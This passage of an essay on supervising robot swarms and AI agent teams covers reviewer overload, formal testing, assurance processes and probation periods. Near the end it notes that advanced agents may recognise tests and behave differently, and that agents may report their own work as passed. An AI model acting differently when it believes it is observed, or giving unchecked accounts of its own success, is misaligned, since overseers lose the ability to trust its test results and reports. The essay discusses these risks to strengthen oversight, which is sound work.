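Giving supervisors power is not enough if their job is impossible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision as an expert, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. Current interfaces are not designed to help with all of this. A supervisor responsible for thousands of agents who can read only a few hundred records may be blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Supervisors need the authority to stop the agents or reduce their number until they can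 supervise them properly.

### Whether formal testing should replace human judgement

If people judge groups so unreliably, testing a swarm or an AI team may seem better than asking whether people trust it. In *Trustworthy Swarms*, Wilson and colleagues (2023) treat testing as one of three routes to trust, along with improving swarms' technical properties and studying how people interact with them. Testing involves specifying what a swarm should do, verifying that it meets the specification, and validating that it does the job people need.

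Tests have advantages over a supervisor's impression because they don't depend on whether a flock looks tidy, and engineers can repeat them after every change. *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024) describes mathematical models for checking whether a swarm will show an emergent behaviour. This includes work on the security of swarms with no fixed limit on their size, which a human observer couldn't check by watching a swarm of every possible size.

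Researchers have also adapted safety assurance to emergent behaviour. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) developed an assurance process called AERoS and applied it to a swarm running a public cloakroom. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) proposes a corroborative approach, in which different kinds of evidence support one another. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) describes the aim as confidence justified by the evidence, in a study of drones that scare birds away from runways.

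Winfield and colleagues propose an assurance process that covers a swarm's whole life. Designers would assess the risks from single robots and from the swarm as a whole, run trials in simulation and with real robots, and return to the design if a test fails. Once the swarm is working, its operators would log what each robot does, how the swarm is arranged and when people intervene. After a serious accident, they would withdraw the whole swarm while an independent team investigates. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarms in real-world use, so nobody has tried the process in full.

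The same approach makes sense for AI teams. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support at least one part of it, testing the team as well as the model. An organisation should test the team with the number of agents, the tools and the rules for sharing information that it will have when it is working.

But tests can't settle everything. Mousavi, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2022) argue that people must specify what would count as trustworthy before they can show that a system is trustworthy, and a specification can be wrong. The sepsis task, for instance, had two goals that couldn't both be met, so a test would have failed every program, and someone would still have had to decide whether lives or money mattered more.

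AI agents, unlike simple robots, may recognise a test and change their behaviour. AISI's May report warns that the most advanced models are increasingly able to do this. A good result may therefore show only how a team behaves when its agents think they are being tested. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic tasks and comparing the results with records from ordinary work, but they can't be sure of removing it.

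Someone must also decide when to rely on the tests. Winfield and colleagues imagine 30 large drones that find and put out forest fires in California. Even a drone that identifies fires perfectly could extinguish a controlled burn or a barbecue, so the researchers would have firefighters approve each response or let the public mark a fire as safe. Testing could establish how well the drones detect fires, but people would still decide which fires to leave alone.

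The governance board would make a similar decision about how closely to watch a swarm. It would start with a probationary period, relax its oversight when unexpected behaviour had become rare enough, and tighten it again after a serious accident. This is a sensible way to match trust to a record, but a short probation can miss rare faults. A swarm with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious fault each day would have a 90% chance of getting through 100 days without one. For AI teams, probation should probably restart whenever a new model replaces the old one, because every instance changes at once.

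To make these decisions, people need to know what the tests covered, who checked the results and how the next job differs from the tested ones, but they don't have to guess a group's quality from how it moves or writes. Supervisors can still make mistakes, particularly if a display shows a green tick without showing whether it came from an independent test or from the agent's own account of its work.
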